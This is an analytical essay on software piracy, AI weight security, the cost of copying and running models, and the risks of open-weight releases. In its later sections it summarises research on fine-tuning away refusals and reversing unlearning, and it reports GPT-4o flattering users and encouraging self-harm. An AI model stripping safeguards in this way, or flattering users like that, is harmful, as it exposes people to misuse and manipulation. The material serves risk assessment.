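The games industry had more success by controlling the hardware, moving towards consoles with closed designs and games on proprietary cartridges. Modern consoles and iPhones run only signed code, so they check a program for the manufacturer's cryptographic signature before running it. Apple's App Store depends on this check. A user can copy an iPhone app's file, but the copy is useless if the phone won't run it. The control isn't complete, because people "jailbreak" phones and consoles to remove such restrictions.

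Sellers of business software relied more on the law. From 1988 Microsoft and its trade associations sued large companies that tolerated unlicensed copies, then sent threatening letters to smaller ones. Companies were much better targets than teenagers because they had money, a reputation and employees who might report them. Vendors of expensive programs also used license servers, which count how many people on a company's network are running a program at once. Customers also came to need more from the seller than the original copy. After Microsoft began regular monthly security updates in 2003, Anderson adds, it became "crazy" for a company to run on unlicensed software.

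Subscriptions and hosted software take this furthest. A subscription program on the user's own computer can check regularly that the user has paid, though a determined person may be able to remove the check, as with a dongle. If the program runs on the seller's servers, the user has no copy to crack. Anderson suggested in 2008 that this might be "the ultimate copyright protection", and found by 2020 that the industry had converged on it. The arrangement is much like that of the payroll bureaus, since the customer depends on the seller for every use.

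### What piracy cost

It is hard to say how much money these attempts saved, because most estimates of piracy come from the industry. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, estimated that 37% of the software on the world's personal computers in 2017 was unlicensed, with a commercial value of about $46 billion. Nobody can count illegal copies directly, so the group inferred the number from surveys and from the gap between the software in use and the software people had paid for.

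Commercial value is also a poor measure of lost sales. If 1,000 people pirate a $500 program, the commercial value of the copies is $500,000. If only one in ten would have bought it, the seller has lost $50,000, and less than that if some of the others buy a later version. In 2010, the US Government Accountability Office reviewed estimates of the harm from counterfeiting and piracy and could not trace three widely quoted government figures to any underlying study.

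William Volckmann's 2024 study estimated how much revenue PC games lose when hackers break their copy protection. It covered dozens of games that used Denuvo, a protection system that hackers broke at very different times after release, and estimated sales from public data such as the number of new user reviews. When hackers broke the protection almost immediately, the game lost about 20% of its revenue on average. When the protection lasted at least 12 weeks, the loss was close to zero, because most sales come early. Protection can therefore be worth paying for even if publishers expect hackers to break it eventually.

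### Leaks and rewrites in 2026

A leak at the AI company Anthropic showed how fast source code now spreads. At the end of March 2026, the company released a version of Claude Code, its programming tool, with a file that let outsiders recover the readable source. Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain startup, found the file and published more than 512,000 lines of code. *Inside Claude Code* reports that people had copied the code more than 40,000 times by the time Anthropic removed it.

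Anthropic sent copyright notices to GitHub, the main site for sharing code, which disabled more than 8,100 copies. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that one of these, belonging to the developer Theo, contained none of the leaked code. The notices did little to contain the leak, and IBTimes UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'* called the removal attempts futile. Another developer, Sigrid Jin, had OpenAI's Codex rewrite the whole program in a different programming language. The new version received 50,000 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, in roughly two hours, according to Kilo's *Claude Code Source Leak*.

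AI makes rewriting software easy enough to threaten licenses even without a leak. The test case is chardet, a small program that detects which character set a text uses. Its license, the LGPL, requires anyone who releases a modified version to use the same license. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) describes how the program's maintainer, Dan Blanchard, had Claude rewrite it and then released the result under the MIT license, which has almost no conditions. The original author, Mark Pilgrim, objected that Blanchard knew the old code well and that using "a fancy code generator" gave him no new rights.

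Blanchard replied that he had started from an empty folder, had told Claude not to use LGPL code, and had checked that the two versions had almost nothing in common. He also reported that the new version ran 41 times as fast as the old. The evidence that the new version is independent of the old one is mixed. Claude looked at the old source at one point and had almost certainly seen it in training. An AI can also easily restyle code so that a comparison tool finds no match. But Richard Fontana, a co-author of the current LGPL, saw no basis for requiring that license on the new version. In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced, he said that as far as he knew nobody had identified any protected material from the old version in the new one.

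Programs whose source code is secret can be reimplemented too. According to TechSpot's *Software is over*, the developer Brandon Thomas was annoyed by Adobe's cancellation fees, and in October 2026 he released free versions of seven Adobe applications under the name ArtCraft. He reportedly built them with Claude's help. Guadamuz (2026) explains in *Recreating Adobe* that the project's makers call it a clean-room reimplementation, meaning that they claim to have worked from public specifications and from watching how Adobe's programs behave, without copying any code. Nobody has yet tested that claim or established how much of the work Claude did.

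Walled Culture's *As predicted, it's happening* goes too far in describing developments like these as the end of copyright for all software, because the courts have yet to rule on such rewrites. But software clearly has less practical protection than before. Decompilation, the reconstruction of something like source code from a finished program, used to take months or years. That effort, as much as the law, kept most people from cloning commercial software.

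Anthropic seems to have begun restricting this use of its models. From about October 27, users found that Claude Code was refusing to recreate existing games. Parreno (2026), in *Anthropic Cracks Down On Claude Vibe Coding Ports And Decompilations*, repeated what one user said was the text of a new rule from Anthropic's servers: "Don't build a recreation of a specific existing game". Anthropic had not announced any change when Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*, reported the complaints, including one from a developer who makes digital versions of board wargames for clients who own the games. Anthropic can apply a rule like this everywhere overnight because the model runs on its machines, but the rule does not affect models that run elsewhere.

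### Is it pointless to secure model weights?

In a January 2025 essay responding to RAND's study, Muffett rejects its premise that protecting weights will become more important as models improve. He compares the effort to three failures he watched closely: the controls on Unix source code, on cryptography, and on copied music and films. He thought AI was going the same way, but faster. Less than two years after the first public leak of a big company's model, hobbyists were running a model with 671 billion weights on $1,500 computers. He would use RAND's recommendations to protect a company's personnel database, but considers them useless for frontier models. He thinks the way to stay ahead is to publish and keep innovating.

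The comparison is weakest on the number of people who hold a copy.

| What was restricted | Who had a copy | How long control lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-computer programs, 1980s | Every buyer | Often not long after launch | Users with debuggers |
| DVD films | Millions of buyers | About three years | DeCSS |
| Unix source code | Universities and companies | About 20 years on paper, far less in practice | Linux |
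| PGP | Anyone who wanted it | Hardly at all | Its author's own release |
| Claude Code's source | Anthropic, until a packaging mistake | About a year | The mistake |

Biddle and colleagues limited their argument to items that thousands or millions of nearly anonymous people receive, and explicitly excluded military and industrial secrets. Unreleased weights are much closer to an industrial secret. If 100 people have access to them, and each has the same 1 in 100,000 chance of leaking them as before, the chance of a leak is about 0.1%. The real chance per person is surely higher, since spies and criminals will try hard to get the weights from such a small group. If it is 0.7%, a leak is about as likely as not. Still, this supports RAND's advice to cut the number of people and systems with access, which Muffett lists among the useless measures.

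Muffett's Unix example is about competition rather than theft. AT&T lost because other people wrote a substitute and gave it away, and better security would not have prevented that. Similarly, a developer can guard its weights perfectly and still lose its lead when a rival publishes an equally good model. Muffett is right that security can't protect a company from this, but his example provides little evidence about whether theft can be prevented, or whether preventing it is worthwhile until a rival catches up.

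Weights are also harder to use than the items in the table. PGP's source code fitted in a book and the program ran on any personal computer, whereas the largest models need a server that few individuals could afford. Fewer people could therefore gain from a stolen copy, but governments and large companies still could, and they are the thieves security planners worry about most.

A stolen model also loses value each time the original developer trains a new one. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) point out in *Open-Access AI* that programmers can develop open-source software in any direction they like, as Apple did when it built the core of its Mac operating system on Berkeley's version of Unix. Someone with only a model's weights can adjust the model but can't retrain it from scratch without the training data. Nobel and colleagues doubt that even a brilliant outside engineer could have turned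 Meta's Llama 2 into Llama 3. In this respect, stolen weights are more like a finished program than like its source code.

A delay could therefore be useful even if the secret eventually gets out. A games company makes most of a game's sales in the first 12 weeks. If a model is good at finding security flaws, a delay of a few months might give other companies time to fix their software. How useful the delay is depends on how soon somebody publishes an equally capable model, and we can't predict that from the history of software.

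The history of software piracy is too reassuring a guide to AI models in one respect. Microsoft could prosper with millions of pirated copies in use because each one cost it at most a sale. If a model could help someone build a weapon, a single copy obtained by a person who wanted to do so might lead to most of the harm, and offering that person a subscription would not prevent it.

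## What does a copy of an AI model cost to make and to run?

Someone who wants to misuse an AI model needs both its files and a machine that can run them. The files are by far the cheaper of the two. Their size is

file size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

where the parameters are the weights. The time to send them is

transfer time in seconds = file size in bits ÷ bandwidth in bits per second

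A model with a trillion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 500 gigabytes, or 4 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit connection can transfer it in about 400 seconds, and a 100-megabit home connection in about 11 hours. *Kimi K2 Thinking* (Willison, 2025) describes such a model, which Moonshot AI released.

Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot AI published in July 2026, is nearly three times as large. Its 2.8 trillion weights would take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each, but the files on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, take up 1.56 terabytes, as Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). More than half of the gap comes from the storage format, which adds an 8-bit scaling factor to every block of 32 weights. This raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight and the total to about 1.49 terabytes. The rest probably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot AI kept at higher precision.

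| Connection | A trillion parameters at 4 bits (500 GB) | Kimi K3 (1.56 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 11 hours | 35 hours |
| 1 gigabit a second | 67 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| 10 gigabits a second | 7 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 400 gigabits a second (inside a data center) | 10 seconds | 31 seconds |

These are best cases, since the slowest link or disk limits the speed of the whole transfer. A mechanical hard disk that writes 200 megabytes a second would take more than two hours to store K3, however fast the connection.

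Cloud companies typically charge several cents a gigabyte to send data out, so sending K3 costs about $100. The files fit on one two-terabyte drive, and the whole copy probably costs less than $300.

### The first copy and the rest

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the cost of a training run from the value its chips lose during the run and the energy they use. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses the group's data to track the cost of the most expensive run to date. By July 2026 that cost had reached hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. If a run costs $400 million and a copy costs $300, training the model costs more than a million times as much as copying it.

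The true ratio is higher because the final training run is only the last step. Denain and Wu note that a company first pays for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, tests of ideas, and whole models it never releases. When Epoch AI included research staff, they made up 29–49% of development cost, compared with 47–67% for hardware and 2–6% for energy. Low figures for training cost often omit most of this spending. For example, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that the $5.576 million estimate for R1's base model excluded earlier research and experiments.

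Suppose that the first copy costs *F* and each further copy costs *c*. The average cost of *n* copies is then

*F*/*n* + *c*

With *F* at $400 million and *c* close to zero, a developer has to recover about $400 from each of a million customers, but only $4 from each of 100 million. This favors large sellers, who can charge less or spend more on the next model. But anyone who gets the files without paying *F* can undercut the developer. For this reason, Kembery (2024) thought in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* that publishing a frontier model's details and weights would be "financial suicide", or at the very least a huge gift to competitors.

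Moonshot AI published K3's weights anyway, and still sells access to the model on its own machines. It charges $3 per million tokens that a user sends and $15 per million that the model writes, which was not a discount price. A token is a fragment of text, averaging about three-quarters of an English word. Customers pay because running K3 themselves is difficult and expensive.

It is unclear whether firms that publish their models' weights can earn enough to pay for frontier training. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do combined. The Chinese firms' income comes from consumer apps, model access, work for companies and governments, licensing fees, and indirectly from cloud services and advertising. Publishing weights may reduce that income, but so may lower prices or a chip shortage.

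A developer also has limited time to recover *F*. Kembery cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls about 1,000-fold in five years. At that rate, a rival could match today's $400 million model for $400,000 in 2031. Stewart (2026) writes in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices fell for any other transformative technology in history. The developer therefore has a strong reason to sell widely and early, and to start on the next model before recovering the cost of the current one.

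### Running a copy

To run at a useful speed, a model needs its weights in fast memory close to the processor. Tech Jack Solutions lists about 141 gigabytes of this memory on Nvidia's H200 chip and 288 on the newer B300. K3 therefore needs at least twelve H200s or six B300s just to hold its weights. Each conversation also takes working memory, so a server with eight B300s is close to the minimum. iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here* reports that Moonshot AI recommends a "supernode", a larger group of closely linked chips.

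AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). Memory makes up 63% of the cost of their components.

Electricity is a smaller expense. An investment pitch, *AI Infrastructure & Datacenter*, says a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips draws about 120 kilowatts. If each B300 draws about as much as a GB200, eight B300s use about 13 kilowatts. Running them for a year at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour costs almost $12,000.

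In one comparison of speeds, K3 produced 32.9 tokens a second, or about 25 words. A single stream at that speed, running all year, would produce about a billion tokens, for which Moonshot AI would charge about $15,600. Now suppose that a private server costs $500,000 and lasts four years. With electricity, it costs about $137,000 a year, so its owner would have to keep about nine such streams busy day and night to save money. (The comparison leaves out the tokens that the user sends, which can be a large part of the bill, and the wages of whoever looks after the server.)

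Batching lets a server handle many streams at once. To produce a token, the chips have to read every weight it uses from memory, which for a single user takes much longer than the arithmetic. If many users' requests arrive together, the chips can read a weight once and apply it to several of them. A company with thousands of customers can therefore run the same file much more cheaply per token than a person running it alone.

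*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the risk of misuse of the largest published models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing power and expertise. That seems right for continuous use on owned hardware, but it is less reassuring for a single project, because people can rent suitable servers by the hour.

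Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is many times the estimated cost of any one training run, though it includes research as well as service to customers.

### Fewer bits, fewer active weights

Quantization makes a model smaller by storing each weight with fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so the software scales each small block of weights to fit the smaller range, then rounds each weight to the nearest available value. This cuts both the file size and the amount of data the chips read for each token to a quarter. Rounding reduces quality somewhat, so Moonshot AI trained K3 with the rounding in place from the fine-tuning stage onward to let the weights adjust to it. Converting K3 to 4 bits does not shrink it, because its weights are already stored that way.

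A sparse model, or "mixture of experts", uses only some of its weights for each token. K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion, or less than 4%. This reduces the arithmetic and the number of weights the machine has to read, but it still has to hold all the weights because the next token may use different ones.

For a single user, memory speed puts a ceiling on output:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the active weights

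A model with 26 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 13 gigabytes. If every token used all the parameters, a laptop whose memory delivers 100 gigabytes a second could produce at most 8 tokens a second, because it would have to read the whole model for each one. If each token uses only 3 billion parameters, the limit is about 67 tokens a second. This sparsity also helps to explain how hobbyists could run DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model on $1,500 computers. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so a used server with plenty of ordinary memory can produce a few tokens a second.

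The table applies the size formula to several models released in 2026. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes the three Trinity models from the American company Arcee AI, and *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (Raschka) describes Laguna S 2.1. The last column is a judgment based on the 4-bit sizes, with some room for working memory.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Size at 16 bits | Size at 4 bits | Smallest practical machine |
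|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Nano | 6 billion | 1 billion | 12 GB | 3 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| Trinity Mini | 26 billion | 3 billion | 52 GB | 13 GB | A laptop with 24 GB of memory |
| Laguna S 2.1 | 118 billion | 8 billion | 236 GB | 59 GB | A workstation with 96 GB |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 800 GB | 200 GB | A server with one B300, or a very large workstation |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 5.6 TB | 1.56 TB as released | A server with eight B300s |

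Some designs use more computation to save memory. Nanbeige 4.2 3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, runs each token through the same 22 layers twice. This doubles the arithmetic in those layers without making the file larger, which suits a device with little memory. Raschka reports that using more than two passes gave barely any improvement and made training much slower.

### How many instances could the training hardware run?

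When training ends, the developer still has the chips it used. The number of instances (continuous streams of output) those chips could run can be calculated from a common estimate of the computation involved.

Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens of text takes about 6*ND* operations. For each token, passing it through the network takes about 2*N* operations, one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about another 4*N*. *Limite 1B* (2026) uses the 6*ND* formula to compare recent models, and for sparse models counts only the active parameters as *N*.

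Generating a token needs only the first step, 2*N* operations. The computing that trained the model could therefore generate

6*ND* ÷ 2*N* = 3*D* tokens

*N* cancels out, because a larger model takes proportionally more work both to train and to run. If the training run lasted *T* seconds and each instance produces *s* tokens a second, the same chips could run

3*D* ÷ (*T* × *s*) instances

With 15 trillion training tokens, a 90-day run and 50 tokens a second per instance, this gives 45 trillion ÷ (7,776,000 × 50), or about 116,000 instances. If each loaded copy of the weights served 50 streams, those instances would need only about 2,300 copies.

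The result depends heavily on the inputs. The Chinese model family Qwen3 was reportedly trained on 36 trillion tokens, which would raise the number of instances to about 278,000. Finishing the same training in 45 days would require twice as many chips, which could then run twice as many instances.

The formula also assumes that chips work as efficiently when generating text as when training. *Dion3* (2026) reports that training very large sparse models on H100 chips typically reaches 40% of the chips' theoretical maximum. Generation is often less efficient because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. If they reached only 10%, the 116,000 instances would fall to 29,000. Long conversations reduce the number further, since each one takes up working memory and the model has to process its input as well as generate output.

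Other omissions make the estimate too low. The 6*ND* formula usually covers only training on text, but developers now also use a lot of computing for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding success. Developers can also run a finished model with fewer bits per number than they used to train it.

Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, argues for measuring chips by their memory and the links between them as well as by operations per second. The choice of measure makes a large difference. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that inference capacity grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

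Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents could run at once based on the supply of memory instead of computing operations. They projected how much high-bandwidth memory manufacturers would ship from 2025 through 2027, worked out how many chips it could supply, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. They got 33–171 million agents using the most capable models, or about 1.9 billion using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model. Running without a break, the agents using the most capable models would work as many hours as 140–700 million full-time employees. Delays in building data centers could postpone this, and there may not be enough demand for that much work.

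A count of instances is also hard to interpret without their speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI on 6% of its computing power. Each would produce 500 words a second, about 20 times K3's speed. There would be less than ten times as many copies as the 116,000 instances above, but together they would produce more than 100 times as much text.

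### Mortal computation

These calculations assume that the same weights work on any suitable chip. In 2022 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton described a kind of computing in which the learned values are useful only on one particular piece of hardware, so the computation is "mortal: it dies with the hardware" (quoted in Kleiner 2024, *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*). Ordinary software is "immortal" because another machine can run the same program or weights after the first one breaks.

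Analog circuits are attractive because they can use less energy than digital ones. A digital chip switches many transistors to multiply two numbers, and uses extra power to keep every signal clearly a 0 or a 1. An analog circuit can multiply by applying a voltage to a component that conducts more or less current, so that the current gives the product, and can add those currents by joining the wires. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, suggested that computers that learn could use very little power this way, as brains do, and would not need such precise manufacturing.

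No two analog devices are quite alike. Suppose a connection in device A passes on only 80% of the signal it should. Training on that device would set the weight to 1.25 to bring the result up to 1. If someone copies the 1.25 to device B, where the same connection passes on 120%, the result is 1.5. With billions of connections, each off by a different amount, the copied weights would probably be useless. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) describes this as a drawback of using a device's natural physics instead of imitating it digitally, because learning can compensate for the device's flaws but makes the network depend on them.

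Such hardware also needs a different way to learn. The usual method calculates how each weight affects the error, which requires an accurate mathematical model of the network. Nobody has such a model for a device with unknown flaws, so Hinton looked for methods that don't need one.

With mortal computation, every device would need its own training, so the average cost would be *F* + *c* however many devices the company made. Training currently costs many millions of dollars, while the most a company could save on a K3 server's electricity is about $12,000 a year. Mortal hardware would therefore make sense only if teaching each device became very cheap, perhaps by having it imitate another, or if the devices were small and simple. Companies would also lose a useful way to speed up training, in which many identical copies learn from different data and pool their changes to the weights.

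The 2023 paper *Mortal Computation*, which develops the idea, nevertheless argues that artificial general intelligence may require it, and emphasizes its advantages at a time of climate change.

It is also unclear how firmly the knowledge would be tied to the device. Kleiner points out that Hinton's description can be read in two ways. The device may perform an ordinary computation that nobody fully knows, in which case someone who measured every component precisely enough could simulate the device on a digital computer and copy the simulation. Or it may do something that ordinary digital computation can't capture. Even in the first case, measuring billions of tiny components might cost more than training a new device, and a thief would find it easier to steal the hardware.

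## What happens once a model's weights are public?

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. It published the code that ran them, but sent the weights only to approved researchers who agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Another user proposed adding the link to Meta's GitHub page, with the stated aim of saving the company bandwidth.

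Meta sent takedown notices to GitHub and Hugging Face. GitHub removed a popular download script, but nobody could switch off the torrent. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that ran LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. At 4 bits per weight, the smallest model took up about 4 gigabytes.

Three days later, researchers at Stanford announced Alpaca, which they had made by training the smallest model to follow instructions. It had cost less than $600, most of it for 52,000 example answers from an OpenAI model. They soon closed their public demonstration, citing hosting costs and weak content filters. But they had already published the examples and the training code, so anyone with the leaked weights could make something similar. By the end of the month, another group of university researchers had made Vicuna from the 13-billion-weight model for about $300.

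In June, two US senators complained to Meta in a letter that its precautions had been minimal. In July, the company released the next version, Llama 2, which almost anyone could download and use commercially.

### Open-weight models in 2026

Most public weights now come from developers who chose to publish them. In early December 2026, the most capable open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November. The best American one was Amazon's Ergo, which came out on 1 December.

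People use open-weight models heavily. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when Casper, O'Brien and colleagues wrote *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Many other people use open-weight models through hosting companies. One of these, Fireworks, processed more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* They put this at twice the volume of OpenAI's service for developers, but the OpenAI figure was from the end of March and excluded ChatGPT.

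Nobody has a reliable count of the models derived from public weights. Toh and Jain (2026) note in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that public sites host millions of models, many of them fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a fairly small number of originals. People also modify models privately, and those who upload a model may not say what they made it from. Researchers can sometimes reconstruct a model's family tree from the weights alone, or test whether two developers trained their models independently.

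### How far behind are they?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open models trail closed ones. It takes an open model's score on the day its weights come out and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least that high. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, scored 337 on an index that combines many tests, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had scored at least that high 64 days earlier. The lag at release was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo. These figures show no steady trend toward zero.

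By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, although neither it nor Fable 5.1 had changed. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. If a new one appears every four months and is two months behind at release, the lag grows from two months to six between releases and averages four.

Epoch AI calculated the lag between open and closed models for each day from January to May 2026, and the average was four months. It used a lenient rule, counting an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one was significantly better. When it required the open model to have the higher score, the average rose to six months.

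Even six months may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones, because open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones. One plausible reason is that developers of open models tune them harder to the public tests. New tests by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, reported in VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn* (2026), suggest that Chinese open models are weaker than earlier estimates implied. Closed developers also don't always release their best models, so the best publicly available models may be behind the best that exist.

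The gap also depends on the skill. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes two kinds of hacking test. In the first, models got five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. In the second, models had to attack simulated networks, including one whose 32 steps would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 only matched a model almost seven months older. The networks had no active defenders, so they were easier than many real targets. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

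Later tests give similar figures. Stewart reports that in October 2026 Epoch AI put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on its cybersecurity index. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks. So "three months behind" is a fair figure for general tests in December 2026, but roughly half a year is a better guess for hacking.

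Models that people can run at home lag further behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough for a home graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

### What the developer gives up

A company that hosts its model can respond to problems in many ways. The table compares these with the options it still has once others have downloaded the weights.

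| Control | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The host can look for signs of misuse | The developer sees nothing |
| Identity checks and rate limits | The host can ask who its users are, cap their use and close accounts | Anyone can run the model as much as their hardware allows |
| Filters | Separate programs can block dangerous requests and answers | The user can switch them off |
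| Labels on output | The host can mark text or images as AI-generated | The user can leave the marks out |
| Patches | The host can update the model for everyone at once | Each holder decides whether to install the new version |
| Withdrawal | The host can switch the model off | Existing copies go on working |
| Refusals learned in training | Users can sometimes get around them | Holders can also train them away |

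Companies that host someone else's open-weight model have the same controls over their customers. For a model like Kimi K3, these controls cover many users, since few can afford the hardware to run it. But a customer who dislikes one company's rules can switch to another or rent a server and run the model there.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version within days. In August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. If someone found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but it could not stop anyone from using the old one.

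Some users want this permanence. AISI points out that a provider can't change or retire a model that users have downloaded. A hospital that has spent a year checking a model's answers, for example, can keep using the version it checked.

Publication can't be undone, so a developer that is unsure about a model can host it first, watch how people use it, and publish the weights after a few months. However, this delays the benefits of publication, and a few months may be too short to reveal rare kinds of misuse.

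### Removing the safeguards

Developers train most chat models to refuse dangerous requests. This training mostly changes how the model responds and leaves its knowledge in place, so more training can undo the refusals.

In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 on computing trying to remove the refusals from the 70-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2. The modified model refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in two standard sets, and its general abilities were about the same as before. Another team needed only around 100 examples to undo a model's safety training. Toh and Jain note that safeguards can also weaken by accident, because fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data makes some models more willing to help with dangerous requests.

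Researchers responded with "unlearning", further training meant to remove the dangerous knowledge itself. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, found that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples could restore the knowledge, so the training had evidently hidden most of it without erasing it.

Other methods are designed to make a model resist later tampering, for instance by simulating attacks during training. Their developers often report that the models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile training. According to Casper and colleagues, when other people test the defenses, the best ones last for several hundred steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) and many fail within dozens. One likely reason is that each method prepares the model for a narrow range of attacks, and outside testers try different ones. Models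 that resist longer tend to lose general knowledge and fluency.

Some leading open models have few safeguards to remove. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found that GLM-5.2 would help develop software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, though it seemed better than other Chinese open models at resisting attempts to trick it. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's hacking tasks, but the refusals barely slowed the testers.

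Developers therefore learn little from a safety test of the published model about the versions that other people make from it. To estimate the risk, a developer has to attack its own model before release and test the result. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight release, gpt-oss, for which the developer had reported doing this.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

It may be easier to keep knowledge out of a model than to remove it afterwards. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which software had removed documents related to biological weapons. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The filtered models knew far less about the subject and did about as well on everything else. They also resisted 10,000 steps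 of training meant to restore the missing knowledge, which used 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Earlier defenses withstood less than a tenth as much.

This is the most encouraging result so far, but Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, describe several weaknesses:

- A filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats if someone gave it a textbook or paper containing the answer. Models that search the web could find such documents themselves.
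- The filter threw out many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones.
- When OpenAI's researchers tried a version of filtering on gpt-oss, it didn't work.
- Filtering seems to suit broad areas of technical knowledge. It does less against simple habits, such as abusive language, or very narrow scientific topics.
- In computer security, attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge, so a filter that removed one side's would probably remove the other's.

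It is also unclear how much protection 10,000 training steps provide. On a small model, that much training might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacker would still need suitable training data, and nobody knows how hard that would be to collect. It might be very hard for a biology novice but not for a laboratory, which has less need of the model.

Filtering has to happen before the most expensive part of training. A company that discovers a gap in its filter afterwards may have to pay for the whole training run again.

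### Harm so far

The best-documented harm comes from image generators, which are much smaller than the leading language models. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

The evidence on language models is weaker. Casper and colleagues mention thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards, and some built for malicious tasks. This shows demand for such models, but not how much damage they do, since some people presumably download them only to get fewer refusals when writing crime fiction.

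GLM-5.3 was the first serious test in computer security. When programmers fix a flaw in Firefox, the corrected code is often public before users receive the update, so an attacker can study the code to find the flaw. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A victim would only have to open a malicious web page.

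Lambert argued that little had visibly changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits that argument a few weeks later, after "Black October", a run of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software. Lambert largely stood by the argument but was "nervous about it". Lambert noted that an attack needs more than an exploit. In the Firefox case, for example, the attacker must also get people to visit the page. Companies were also finding and fixing flaws faster than before, Lambert pointed out.

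Lambert is right that the worst predictions have not come true. But the absence of visible harm is weak evidence, because the developer can't see who uses its model and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. The October disclosures are equally weak evidence for the opposing view, because closed models also find flaws.

### Benefits

Public weights let outsiders study a model in ways its developer might not allow. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a network, often requires access to the weights, and so do many tests of tamper resistance. DeepSeek-R1's release, for example, let independent safety researchers work on a model close to the frontier, though they still couldn't repeat its training without the data.

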